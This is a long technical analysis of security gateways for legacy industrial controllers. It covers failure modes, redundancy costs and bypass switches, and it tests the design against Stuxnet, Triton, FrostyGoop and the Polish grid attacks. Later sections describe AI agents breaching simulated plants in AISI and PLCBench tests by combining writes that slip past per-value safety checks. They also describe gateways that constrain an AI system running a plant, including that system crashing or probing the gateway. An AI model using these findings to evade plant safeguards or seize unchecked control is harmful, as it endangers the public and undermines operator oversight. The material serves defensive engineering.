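A fail-open gateway joins its two ports when it stops working, as if it were a cable. On copper wiring, the gateway's power supply holds a relay's contacts apart, and a spring closes them to join the ports when the power fails. On optical fibre, a small moving mirror or prism redirects the light in a similar way.

Detecting a software crash requires a watchdog timer, like the one in a PLC. The gateway's program must reset the timer every fraction of a second, and if the resets stop, the timer releases the relay. Because a faulty program could keep resetting the timer while discarding every message, a better design resets it only after a test message has passed all the way through the gateway.

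The changeover relay takes a few milliseconds to switch, and the Ethernet devices at each end may need a second or more to re-establish their connection. This delay doesn't matter for a water tank, but a protective relay that needs a measurement every half millisecond could not provide protection until measurements resumed.

Failing open is harder for authenticating gateways because they work in pairs. If the box at the waterworks tank fails and connects its ports directly, the PLC receives commands that are still tagged or encrypted and discards them. No commands get through, just as if the box had failed closed. To keep commands flowing, the control-room box would have to start sending plain messages, and an intruder who could trigger that change could turn off authentication for the site.

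### The case for each

A fail-closed gateway stops all traffic when it fails. IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the international industrial security standard that covers whole systems, requires this capability at the higher two of its four security levels. When a boundary's protection fails, the system must be able to block all communication across that boundary without interfering with safety functions.

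Plant engineers often prefer a gateway that lets traffic through when it fails. Hadley and colleagues, who tested the serial encryptors for the US government, list the aims of a control system in order of priority as personnel safety, reliable operations, data integrity and confidentiality. A security device that cuts operators off from a working plant reverses that order. Cibin and colleagues report that grid operators are often reluctant to install devices that can block traffic.

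The engineers Hadley and colleagues interviewed already expected to lose 1 to 3% of their communications, and even unreliable gateways would add little to that. But a routine loss is usually a single message, which the control room can request again, whereas a failed gateway can cut off a site for a whole working day.

In most cases, what the plant does without commands should decide whether a gateway fails open or closed. The waterworks PLC keeps filling the tank on its own, so its gateways can fail closed, and the operators lose only their view of the site and the ability to intervene. A sewage station's gateways can also fail closed if its PLC starts the pumps by itself. A substation cannot do without trip orders, and both ways of failing are bad there, so a second gateway matters more than how the first one fails.

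### What 200 gateways would cost in lost hours

The water company's 100 sites need 200 gateways. If each fails once in ten years and takes 8 hours to repair, the company has 20 failures and 160 gateway-hours of failure a year. During those hours, fail-closed gateways stop commands and readings, while fail-open gateways let commands pass unchecked, assuming the other box in the pair also switches to plain messages.

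Each site has two gateways, so it averages 1.6 hours of gateway downtime a year, or about 0.02% of the time. This assumes that each repair takes 8 hours, which requires a technician with a spare to leave at once. If repairs take three days, total downtime across all sites rises to 1,440 hours a year.

ANSSI (2015), the French government's cybersecurity agency, suggests a redundant pair of firewalls where availability is critical. With two gateways at each position, either able to carry the traffic, the company has 400 gateways and 40 failures a year, but commands stop only when both gateways at a position are broken at once. Each gateway is out of service for about one hour in 11,000. If failures are independent, both are out for about one hour in 120 million, which adds up to less than a minute a year across the fleet.

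Failures are rarely that independent. A lightning strike, a shared power supply or a faulty update can disable both boxes together.

| Arrangement | Box failures a year | Hours a year stopped or unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway at each position | 20 | 160 |
| Two at each position, independent failures | 40 | Under 0.02 |
| Two at each position, one failure in 20 disabling both | About 40 | About 16 |

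Untested standbys cause a similar problem. If technicians test them once a year, a failed standby goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about 5% are dead at any time. About one of the 20 active gateways that fail each year would then have no working standby.

The extra 200 gateways would cost $300,000 before installation, at the $1,500 price assumed earlier. Paying a technician $100 an hour to stand at the affected sites for all 160 hours would cost $16,000 a year, or $160,000 over ten years. For slow water tanks, the technician is cheaper, and most failures would not require a technician on site.

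For faster processes, the standby has to take over without a gap. Herath and colleagues mention PRP and HSR, network protocols that send two copies of every message by different paths. The receiver keeps the copy that arrives first and ignores the other, so losing one path causes no delay. Each path then needs its own gateway, and both must fail closed. If one failed open, it could let through an intruder's command that the other refused.

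A standby gateway also needs the active gateway's current state, including its timers. The enforcer described earlier gives the PLC 20 minutes to switch the pump off after the water reaches 450 cm. If the active gateway fails after 19 minutes and the standby starts counting from zero, the pump could run for 39 minutes, but the water would reach the 500 cm brim after 25. A single gateway that restarts after a crash has the same problem unless it stores its timers where a power cut cannot erase them.

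### When an attacker causes the failure

These figures apply only to accidental failures. If an intruder can crash a fail-open gateway, the intruder chooses when the line is unchecked, and the 0.02% is no longer meaningful. Crashing a fail-closed gateway lets an intruder stop traffic but not issue commands, though stopping traffic can still do damage at a plant that needs commands.

A malformed message might crash the software, and a flood of messages might overload it. Zvabva and colleagues warn that a targeted flood may overload any firewall, however fast. Herath and colleagues' tag check rejected a flood of 1,000 false messages a second without congestion, whereas a well-designed substation network normally carries far fewer than 100 GOOSE messages a second. A larger flood might still overload the check.

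A designer can make the gateway respond differently to different causes of failure. Cutting the power usually requires being at the site, where an intruder could work the pump by hand, so having the relay fail open on loss of power adds little risk, provided that nobody can switch the supply off over a network. An attacker can cause crashes and overloads remotely, so the gateway should respond to those by failing closed and restarting itself. A small separate circuit has to tell the cases apart, because crashed software cannot.

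The distinction matters especially if an AI system runs the plant. It sends messages all day, and one of them might crash the gateway, by accident or otherwise. If the gateway then failed open, the AI system it was meant to limit could send commands unchecked.

### The emergency bypass switch

McLaughlin and colleagues' bypass switch is a fail-open mechanism that a person operates on purpose. It is most likely to be needed during an urgent repair, when their verifier might take many minutes to check a new program.

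Suppose technicians at each of the 100 sites also use the switch to save time, for half an hour once a month. The fleet then runs unchecked for 600 hours a year, nearly four times as long as the failures would account for. One switch that someone forgets for a year adds 8,760 hours. A few precautions would keep the total down:

- The switch should need a key and return to normal by itself, perhaps after 30 minutes. Anyone who needs longer can turn it again.
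- Turning it should sound an alarm at the site and in the control room. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest an analogue alarm for reporting rejected programs, since an intruder on the network could suppress an ordinary notification, and the same wiring could report the switch.
- A recorder outside the gateway should log each use, with the time, the key and the reason. If one site uses the switch far more than the others, its rules are probably refusing legitimate work.

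The time limit does not undo changes made while the switch was on, so a program loaded during those 30 minutes stays in the PLC after the gateway resumes checking. As soon as the switch returns to normal, the gateway should read the program back and check it, and keep the alarm on until the program passes. A compromised PLC could return a false copy, so after any unexplained bypass, an engineer should reload the program from a trusted source.

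## Testing the design against Stuxnet, Triton and later attacks

Stuxnet hid its changes to a PLC from the people who ran the plant, so a PLC that returns a false copy of its program is a realistic worry. Investigators have published enough about Stuxnet and two later attacks, Triton and FrostyGoop, to estimate what a gateway would have done in each of the four positions: on the control-room line, on the programming port, on the PLC's wiring, and at the drive or valve. A gateway that checks physical effects needs a rule, so the estimate also depends on whether the plant's engineers could have written the right one before anyone knew of the attack.

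### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had a single target, Iran's nuclear programme, according to *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*, an account by The Langner Group, the consulting firm of German control system security specialist Ralph Langner. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a study for the security company Symantec, describes Stuxnet's final goal as changing the code on PLCs so that they worked as the attackers intended, while hiding the changes from the operators.

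Teaching slides from the University of Padua describe Stuxnet's likely route to the PLC. Somebody may have carried the malware into the plant on a removable drive. It then spread between Windows computers in search of engineering workstations, most of which had no network connection. From a workstation, it could load its own code into the PLC the same way an engineer would load a legitimate program.

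*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks on the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. One raised the pressure inside them, and the other spun their rotors too fast. The pressure attack was more complex, according to the passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. Symantec found an attack on the plant's valves in an early version of Stuxnet and thinks its makers later dropped it in favour of changing the centrifuges' speed. During the valve attack, the malware showed operators a recording of the plant's normal readings and blocked any change they tried to make to the valves.

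The amount of damage Stuxnet did is uncertain because Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded only that the malware could have caused an unusually large number of failures over a short period.

A gateway on the line between the control room and the PLC would have missed Stuxnet's harmful commands, because they came from the PLC's own program. If the gateway authenticated readings, it would have given the recorded readings valid tags, since they came from the genuine PLC. The recording would also have defeated any gateway that relied on the PLC instead of its own sensor to monitor the plant.

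A program check on the programming port would have had a better chance. The infected workstation had to send its code to the PLC, so a separate computer on that path would have analyzed what the code did even if the workstation's own screen hid it. McLaughlin and colleagues' Trusted Safety Verifier would have needed a rule such as G (speed ≤ limit), where "speed" is the motor speed the program commands. Delaying the attack would not have evaded the check, because the verifier assumes any timer may have finished at any scan.

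The rule for the valve attack was harder to write, because a PLC program sets valve positions but the pressure depends on how much gas is flowing. An engineer would have had to write down which valve positions are safe in which conditions, or give the verifier a model of the gas.

A command check between the PLC and the machinery needs the same rules, but it would have read the true pressure instead of the recording. One gateway there could have caught both attacks if it could read the link to the motors and someone had set its limits for both pressure and motor speed.

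A check at the motor drive would have caught only one of Stuxnet's two attacks, the one that changed the settings of the frequency converters, which control how fast motors turn. A separate limiter on each converter's output, set to a single maximum speed, would have stopped the rotors from spinning too fast, but it would not have stopped the attack on the valves. A maximum speed stored in the converter itself gives less protection if the PLC can change the setting.

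Symantec describes Stuxnet as pushing machinery outside its "safe or normal performance envelope", and "safe" and "normal" lead to different rules. A safe maximum speed depends on the strength of the rotor and rarely changes. A rule based on the normal range would also catch an order to run too slowly, but it would block every start-up, because the rotor has to pass through low speeds. A process engineer who wasn't thinking of sabotage would probably still set a maximum speed, but might more easily leave out the rule about valves.

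### Triton

In August 2017, the safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical site shut the process down, and investigators later found malware in the system's controllers, according to the US defence study *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, worked on certain versions of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* repeats the US government's attribution of the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

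The security company Mandiant, then part of FireEye, investigated the attack. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers spent almost a year in the target's networks before they reached the engineering workstation for the safety system. They started in the company's office network and worked towards the plant. They gained a foothold in the system that ran the process but did not use it to tamper with anything. They worked on the safety controllers outside normal hours, when fewer people were there to react to an alarm.

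Each controller has a key switch that prevents anyone from loading a new program when it is set to RUN or REMOTE, according to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's first analysis of the malware. A CISA advisory notes that the malware could install itself only with the key at PROGRAM. Since the attack stopped a running process, the key must have been at PROGRAM while the plant was operating.

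ICS-CERT advises owners to turn the key only when they need to, but accepts that some plants change often and need frequent reprogramming. Schneider Electric recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is at PROGRAM. An alarm on a gateway's bypass switch guards against the same habit.

CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes how the malware altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory. The controller then accepted the attackers' commands from any device on the safety network, even with the key at RUN, because the physical key works only if the controller's software enforces its position. Turning the key back to RUN would not have locked the attackers out, although a full reset would have removed the malware.

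The attackers seem to have caused the shutdown by accident. According to the US defence case study, the safety system stopped the plant because a check on its own code failed. Nozomi Networks, citing FireEye, writes that the controllers entered a failed state, which triggered an automatic shutdown. FireEye, as quoted by Security Affairs, had moderate confidence that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage. ICS-CERT notes that losing the safety system does not by itself disrupt a healthy process, so physical harm would have required a second attack on the process.

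The plant benefited from a fail-safe design that stops the process when a controller may be faulty. This works at a petrochemical site, where shutdown is usually the safe state, but it would not suit a sewage station.

### Why a gateway cannot make up for altered firmware

A gateway upstream of a controller checks each message on the assumption that the controller will do what the message specifies and nothing more. This assumption fails if the controller's firmware has been altered. The controller may then ignore a "stop" command, act without receiving any message, or treat a harmless-looking message as a different command. A proof attached to the command does not help, because it applies only to a model in which the controller follows its program.

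A gateway on the programming port could only have helped before the infection, when the malicious program was on its way to the controller. A rule about the plant would probably have let the program through, because it was written to change the firmware, not to move a valve. The gateway would have needed a rule that a program may change only its own data in memory, which is close to the property that Necula and Lee's packet filters had to prove in 1996. But the attackers got past the firmware's protections through a flaw the manufacturer didn't know about. If the gateway's model of the firmware had also left out that flaw, the malicious program might have come with a valid proof that it obeyed the rule.

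A cruder but more reliable rule would have been for the gateway to refuse every program unless someone on site had turned a key on the gateway itself. Malware in the controller cannot override that key, because the controller's software is not involved in reading it. The protection still depends on staff turning the key back afterwards, which they apparently had not done with the controller's own key.

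Authentication would have added little protection. CISA warns that the controllers' lists of permitted network addresses are not an effective defence, because an attacker can use the engineering workstation, which is on the list. Later controllers accept only digitally signed programs, but the signing certificates are stored on the same workstation.

To prevent harm after the infection, the plant would have needed equipment that did not depend on the safety controller. A box on the controller's wiring could have measured the pressure and temperature directly. Because the danger was that the controller would fail to shut the plant down, the box would have had to do so itself, making it a second safety system. A relief valve does the same job for one hazard, overpressure, without software.

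### Heating in Lviv

Command filtering is better suited to FrostyGoop than to the other attacks, as this malware communicates with industrial equipment using ordinary Modbus commands. The industrial security company Dragos found it in April 2024 (Dragos, 2024). The Security Service of Ukraine told Dragos about an attack that January on a district heating company in Lviv, and Dragos assesses that the attackers used FrostyGoop.

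According to SecurityWeek's summary of the Dragos report, the attackers sent Modbus commands directly from their own computers to the heating company's ENCO controllers. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that had no monitoring, so the operators could not see what was happening. The controllers then gave false readings showing that the water was hot when it was cold. The system stopped heating the water and pumped it cold to people's homes.

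The scale of the attack is disputed. Dragos writes that the facility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days, in sub-zero temperatures. The security vendor Trout reports a competing account from SCADASEC, based on official Ukrainian sources. In that account, the attack affected 324 heating units, and half of the supply was back within 6 hours and all of it within 13. SCADASEC also questions whether the ENCO controllers were involved in the way Dragos describes.

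If Dragos is right, a gateway in front of each controller would have blocked the commands, because the attackers had no key and their messages would have failed authentication. A filter without keys might also have worked if the attackers changed settings that operators never need to change. The same filter could have blocked the old firmware if it arrived over the same connection. A single gateway at the heating company's control room would not have helped, because none of this traffic would have passed through it.

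But a much cheaper measure might also have worked. Dragos assesses, with moderate confidence, that the attackers targeted controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Disconnecting those controllers from the internet, or fitting an ordinary firewall that accepts messages only from the control room, would have blocked the attack as Dragos describes it. Unit 42, part of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, has not confirmed a report that the attackers first broke in through a router. If they did, a firewall that trusted the company's internal network might not have stopped them, and authentication would have been worth its extra cost.

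A rule about physical effects would have been awkward here because the harm came from the heating stopping. The rule would have to require the heating to come on within a set number of minutes after the water fell below a certain temperature. Only an enforcer with its own thermometer and the ability to turn on the heating could apply it.

Some controllers were still exposed to the internet in 2026. In an advisory reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code*, the US government tells owners of Rockwell PLCs to put them behind a secure gateway and firewall instead of connecting them directly. It also tells them to set the controller's physical mode switch to "run", which would have kept Triton out.

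### AI agents on simulated industrial networks

The Triton attackers spent almost a year working to reach a few controllers of one make. AI agents could reduce the work such attacks take, and two sets of tests published in 2026 cover different parts of such an attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model could not complete it. The model got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computing, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either.

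In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The simulated networks are small, have no defenders, and give the model initial access. The model also faces no penalty for setting off alarms, which the Triton attackers took great care to avoid. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace has held, the length has doubled about once since the May result.

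*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) begins where AISI's tests end. It gave AI agents network access to four commercial PLCs that controlled simulated processes. Each agent had a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about, but no information about the PLC's protocol, its program or the meaning of its memory addresses. The agent could read and write values but was not allowed to replace the program. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

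The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, which averaged about half an hour of PLC time each. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models succeeded in 37 of 192. Every combination of PLC and process had at least one success.

In 98 runs the agent never got a valid reading from the PLC, mostly because it could not work out the manufacturer's protocol. When the researchers ran the same processes on a software PLC that used Modbus TCP throughout, the agents made a write that could affect the process in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the real PLCs. Attaching an obscure old controller to a converter that uses a common protocol may therefore remove an obstacle for an attacker, though Zhou and colleagues regard that obstacle as something that slows attackers rather than as a security boundary.

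A gateway designer has most to learn from how the agents got past the protection in the PLC programs:

| Simulated process | Harmful state | Protection in the PLC program | Successes among runs with a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Recovery starts at 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heated vessel | Temperature above 130°C | Heating trips off above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C together | High-level recovery leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
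| Four linked tanks | Tank 3 above 85% while tank 4 is between 45% and 60% | Lockout responds only when an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

The first two cases are badly chosen limits, which an engineer can correct by changing a number. In the other two, a combination of values causes the harm, and a filter that checks each setting only against its own permitted range will let it through. The gateway has to read both values together and apply a rule such as G ¬(high ∧ hot). At the waterworks, the combination was an open hatch and a stopping level of 450 cm, each acceptable alone.

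Zhou and colleagues recommend checking each write against the current state of the process and making sure that safety mechanisms do not depend on values that the same connection can change. The float switch at the waterworks meets the second condition, but the stopping level in register 10 does not. Zhou and colleagues did not test any of these defences, and their simulations did not include operators who might have stepped in.

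They also recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. When they gave agents more detailed information about the process, the share of runs that went from a relevant write to the harmful state rose from 44% to 64%. This recommendation is harder to apply to an AI system that runs a plant, because the system needs both the data and the permission. A gateway that restricts it therefore has to work against a sender that knows the process well.

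The same result matters for the gateway's error messages. Naming the rule behind each refusal helps an honest operator, but it could also reveal the exact limits to a hostile agent. The gateway could show the explanation on a screen in the control room and tell the sender only that the command was refused. It should also raise an alarm after several refusals in a row, since an agent looking for a gap will usually be refused many times.

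### The attacks by gateway position

The table follows the official and company reports on each attack. It assumes one box in the position shown, either directly in front of the controller or on its wiring, with a suitable rule already written. Triton has two rows because the answers differ before and after the malware reached the firmware.

| Attack | Line carrying operators' commands | Programming port | PLC's sensor and actuator wiring | At the drive or valve |
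|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, pressure | Misses it | Catches it with a rule on valve positions | Catches it with a pressure limit and its own reading | A speed limiter misses it |
| Stuxnet, rotor speed | Misses it | Catches it with a maximum speed | Catches it with a maximum speed | Catches it with a maximum speed |
| Triton, loading the malware | Misses it | Catches it if programs need a key turned on the gateway | Misses it | Misses it |
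| Triton, a shutdown that never comes | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the box can shut the plant down | A relief valve limits one hazard |
| FrostyGoop | Catches it by authentication, and perhaps by filtering | Could refuse the old firmware, but misses the commands | Catches it only if the box can turn on the heating | Misses it |
| AI agents with write access in *PLCBench* | Catches only the combinations in its rules | Misses it, as the agents loaded no programs | Catches only the combinations in its rules | Catches single values past a limit |

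A gateway on the line that carries operators' commands does well only against FrostyGoop. The wiring column has the most favourable entries, but in two of them the box must be able to operate the plant, which adds a hazard. Boxes on both the programming port and the wiring would have had some chance against every attack in the table, but the wiring box is also the most expensive to fit to an old PLC with many inputs and outputs.

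Three attacks and one laboratory study are a small sample, and none of the victims had a gateway of this kind. Stuxnet's makers built it for one plant, and the Triton attackers wrote software for specific versions of one controller. Attackers who prepare so carefully would probably have found the gateway and tried to disable it or take control of it before attacking the PLC.

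## Protecting the gateway, its cabling and its enclosure

In Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025, attackers disabled the devices that connect old serial equipment to a network. At one Polish plant they also got in through a router and a PLC that each joined two networks. None of these devices checked commands, but a gateway that does would sit in the same position and be exposed to the same attackers.

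### Disabled converters in Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, they opened breakers remotely with what the companies believed were stolen login details, and corrupted the firmware of serial-to-Ethernet converters at the substations. The US investigators based their account on interviews at six organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence.

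*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the training institute SANS, calls the attack on the converters "blowing the bridges". Because of it, operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers, though it did not cause the outage. Engineers restored the power in about six hours by driving to the substations, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later.

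Gateways that authenticate commands would probably not have prevented the outage, because the intruders sent many of their commands through the companies' own control systems. The intruders would also have had the same reason to destroy any gateways on those lines as they had to destroy the converters.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, every affected farm had Moxa converters that still used the factory login. The attackers reset the converters, changed the password and gave each one an unreachable network address. They also damaged the farms' remote terminal units, which directly caused the grid operators to lose contact with the farms, though these kept generating electricity.

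The attack seems to have been partly automated. It worked upwards through the network addresses at each site and skipped the rest of a segment when it failed on one device. Some sites had set their own password on the computer that runs the operator's screen. The attackers failed to guess it, and those computers survived.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a second target, a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped an S7-300 and two newer Siemens PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. They also locked staff out of seven Moxa converters and three network switches. The operators reloaded the PLCs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Because maintenance was under way, plant staff first blamed a contractor's engineers, much as the staff at Maroochy had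 blamed faulty installation.

The attackers' route into this plant matters most to a gateway designer. Polish grid operators require control traffic between their network and a wind farm to use a serial link, so that an intruder at the farm cannot easily reach them. At one farm, a cellular router met this requirement by connecting to the remote terminal unit over a serial line. But the router also had an Ethernet port for administration, connected to a network the attackers had taken over. From the router they entered the grid operator's private mobile network, where any device could connect to any other. There they found a PLC at the heating plant that still had its factory password. They used it as a tunnel into the plant and wrecked it before they left.

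The grid operators had set a rule for control traffic but none for the router's administration port. A gateway can have the same gap if it checks every Modbus message correctly but lets anyone on the network log in and switch the checking off. The ports that carry messages should therefore not accept logins, and staff should configure the gateway through a separate port inside a locked cabinet.

The water company also has too few spares for a simultaneous attack. It has 200 gateways and 20 spares, which is plenty for 20 random failures a year. If an attacker disabled all 100 tank-side gateways in one night, four technicians would need 25 working days to repair them, at the 8 hours per gateway assumed earlier. If the attacker had ruined the hardware, most sites would also have to wait for new gateways. Using two makes of gateway would limit the damage, but the company would have to maintain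 both.

### Making the software small enough to check

A gateway that runs less software is easier to verify and gives attackers fewer targets. *Modeling and Machine-Checking Bump-in-the-Wire Security for Industrial Control Systems* (Sabraoui, Hieb and colleagues, 2019) presents a design for an authenticating Modbus gateway built around seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel. seL4 keeps programs in separate areas of memory and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has set up.

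The design has four components. One handles the trusted line to the old equipment, and another handles the untrusted line to the outside. A third checks that each message is well-formed Modbus, and the fourth computes and checks authentication tags. When a message arrives from outside, the component on the untrusted side numbers it and sends it to both checkers. The component on the trusted side releases the message to the equipment only if it passes both checks. An intruder who took over the untrusted side could still send invalid data to the checkers, but could not read the key or write to the equipment directly.

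Sabraoui and colleagues described this design in TLA+, a mathematical language for systems whose parts run at the same time. An automatic checker explored the states the design could reach. It tested invariants, such as "only a valid message reaches the trusted line", and liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, such as "every valid message gets through". Without the liveness properties, a gateway that blocked everything would pass.

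The checker could not try every message, since a Modbus message in text form can carry up to 504 characters of data. Sabraoui and colleagues instead gave it a selection of valid messages, messages that were too short or too long, messages with forbidden characters, and every possible single character. Even the simplest version of the full model took about ten minutes to check and produced tens of millions of states, so they checked most components separately, at around 10,000 states each, and relied on seL4 to keep the components apart.

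The paper concludes that the device is "immune" to forged and replayed messages, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It checks a model and leaves verified code for future work. The model treats the tag check as a yes or no, because other researchers had already verified that code. A number in each message is meant to stop replays, but none of the listed properties covers it. The design also does not check the physical effects of commands.

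Checking a design can still find serious mistakes. Sabraoui and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the secure version of DNP3 that found a previously unknown attack. An intruder without the key could have replayed critical commands, even if programmers had followed the standard correctly.

### What attackers could do to a verified helicopter

Stronger evidence for this approach comes from HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. At the start and at each later test, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, the source code and the design documents. At the start they took over the quadcopter in flight, and Fisher's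 *DARPA's HACMS Program* reports that they easily took control of the helicopter too.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common programming errors. They proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and that it would eventually act on every genuine message that reached it. The attackers spent another six weeks and failed to break in by radio.

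In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide each vehicle's mission computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and the other for Linux and the unverified camera software. The attackers received full administrator rights in the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, but they could not leave their partition or disrupt the flight. Later the researchers added a verified check that kept the helicopter inside a set area, even when a dishonest maintenance worker loaded malware or a camera arrived already infected.

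This is probably the best practical test of the idea behind a verified gateway, since the attackers knew the design and started from inside. But the programme excluded physical access to the vehicles and assumed that the hardware was correct. At an unstaffed pumping station, an intruder could physically reach the gateway. The proofs also did not cover radio jamming, which could stop messages from arriving.

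Fisher and colleagues call the method a "cyber-retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The researchers could change the vehicles' computers, replacing the quadcopter's processor and moving old software onto a new foundation. The owner of an old PLC cannot do either, so the method applies only to the gateway.

They also advise against verifying existing code, because writing a program and its proof together is easier, and against verifying everything. A gateway could run its message checks as small verified components and put its logging and status display in an unverified partition, where a fault could not affect the checks.

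Fisher and colleagues attribute 11 person-years of the work on seL4 to the proof itself, two to designing and writing the kernel and nine to improving the tools, and nobody has to repeat that work. If a gateway's own components needed a tenth as much proof effort, at an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the cost would be $220,000. That is $1,100 each for the company's 200 gateways, nearly as much as the hardware, or about $2 each for a maker that sold 100,000. Verification therefore makes more sense for a standard product than for a one-off project. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, supporters expect the early work to pay for itself by removing most debugging.

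Proofs also don't catch errors in their assumptions. Another researcher tested compilers with random programs and found mistakes even in CompCert, a verified compiler. The mistakes were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware.

### Keys, updates and changes to the rules

The gateways at the two ends of the line need different protection. A gateway at a tank should hold only the key for its own site, so that someone who steals it can forge commands only to that tank. The control room holds the keys for all 100 sites, whether in one device or in a hundred, but it is easier to guard because staff are there all day.

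Sabraoui and colleagues assume that both ends already share a key, and one of their invariants is that the key never changes. That is reasonable for a model, but a working system has to replace keys when a contractor leaves or a gateway goes missing, and the replacement procedure needs as much checking as the procedure for using the keys.

Reused passwords are a similar risk. CERT Polska says companies in the Polish renewable energy industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen account may give access to dozens of them. A gateway's maker can prevent this by giving each unit its own password at the factory and printing it inside the cabinet.

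Software updates need their own check. Most of the affected Polish farms used Hitachi terminal units, and the attackers loaded corrupted firmware into them through the factory account. Some of the units could check the firmware's digital signature, which shows that it comes from the maker and that nobody has altered it, but no owner had switched this feature on. A flaw in those versions would have let attackers bypass it anyway.

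A gateway should therefore check signatures from the start, with no setting to turn the check off. It should also refuse versions older than its own, because an old version may contain a flaw that the maker has fixed. This makes it harder to undo a bad update, so the company should try each new version on a spare gateway for a few weeks before installing it.

The gateway's maker can vouch for its software, but changing a safety rule requires knowledge of the tank that the maker doesn't have. At the waterworks, the company could require two of three named people to sign any new rule, at least one of them a process engineer. A technician on site would then turn a key on the gateway to accept it. A single stolen account or dishonest employee would not be enough to change a rule.

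The same requirement must apply to changing the list of signatories, or an intruder could add names to it. This is a small version of the meta-contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. An AI system that runs the plant may draft a rule, but it should not hold any signing keys or control the computer on which people sign. The signatories also need to read the rule on a screen that the system cannot alter.

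### The cable between the gateway and the pump

Authentication tags protect messages only as far as the tank-side gateway. The short line from the gateway to the PLC, and the wiring from the PLC to the pump, therefore need more physical protection than the miles of line leading to the gateway.

The cable in the pump house needs protecting even though an intruder there can already start the pump with the hand switch. The switch works only while the intruder is present, but a small radio device attached to the cable would let them start the pump remotely at any time, and they could do the same at other sites. The cable to the level sensor also needs protecting, because a false reading can make a harmful command look safe.

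CNSSI 7003, issued by the US committee that sets security policy for national security systems, addresses a comparable problem. It covers protected distribution systems, which are cable routes that carry unencrypted classified information through places where people without clearance may go. In a hardened route, the cable runs through steel pipe or ducting with permanently sealed joints. In an alarmed route, sensors detect anyone disturbing the cable or its conduit. Guards can also keep a route under constant watch. Routes without alarms or constant watch rely on regular inspections, whose frequency depends on who can reach the cable and how serious the threat is.

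Those rules are meant to stop people from listening, whereas a waterworks needs to stop people from sending commands. Steel conduit and alarms work against both, because either kind of intruder has to reach the wire. Sealed joints are a nuisance in a pump house, though, because technicians replace cables and sensors there during normal maintenance. A cheaper arrangement is to put the gateway and the PLC in the same locked steel cabinet, which reduces the cable between them to a few centimetres. The pump and sensor cables would then run in conduit, with a loop of wire that triggers an alarm if somebody cuts it. The loop will not detect an intruder who opens the conduit without breaking anything.

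### Enclosures and seals

A tamper-evident box shows that someone has opened it, which helps only if someone inspects it. A tamper-responding box detects the opening and acts at once, usually by erasing its keys. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, uses both in its four levels of physical security.

| Level | What the box must do | What it would mean at a pump house |
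|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use ordinary production-quality parts | No protection from anyone who opens the cabinet |
| 2 | Show evidence of tampering, with seals or coatings, and hide its insides from view | Protection only as good as the inspections |
| 3 | Resist opening, and erase its keys when someone removes a cover | A battery for the sensor, and a visit after each false alarm |
| 4 | Detect intrusion from any direction, and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature | Probably too costly for 100 tanks, though possible in the control room |

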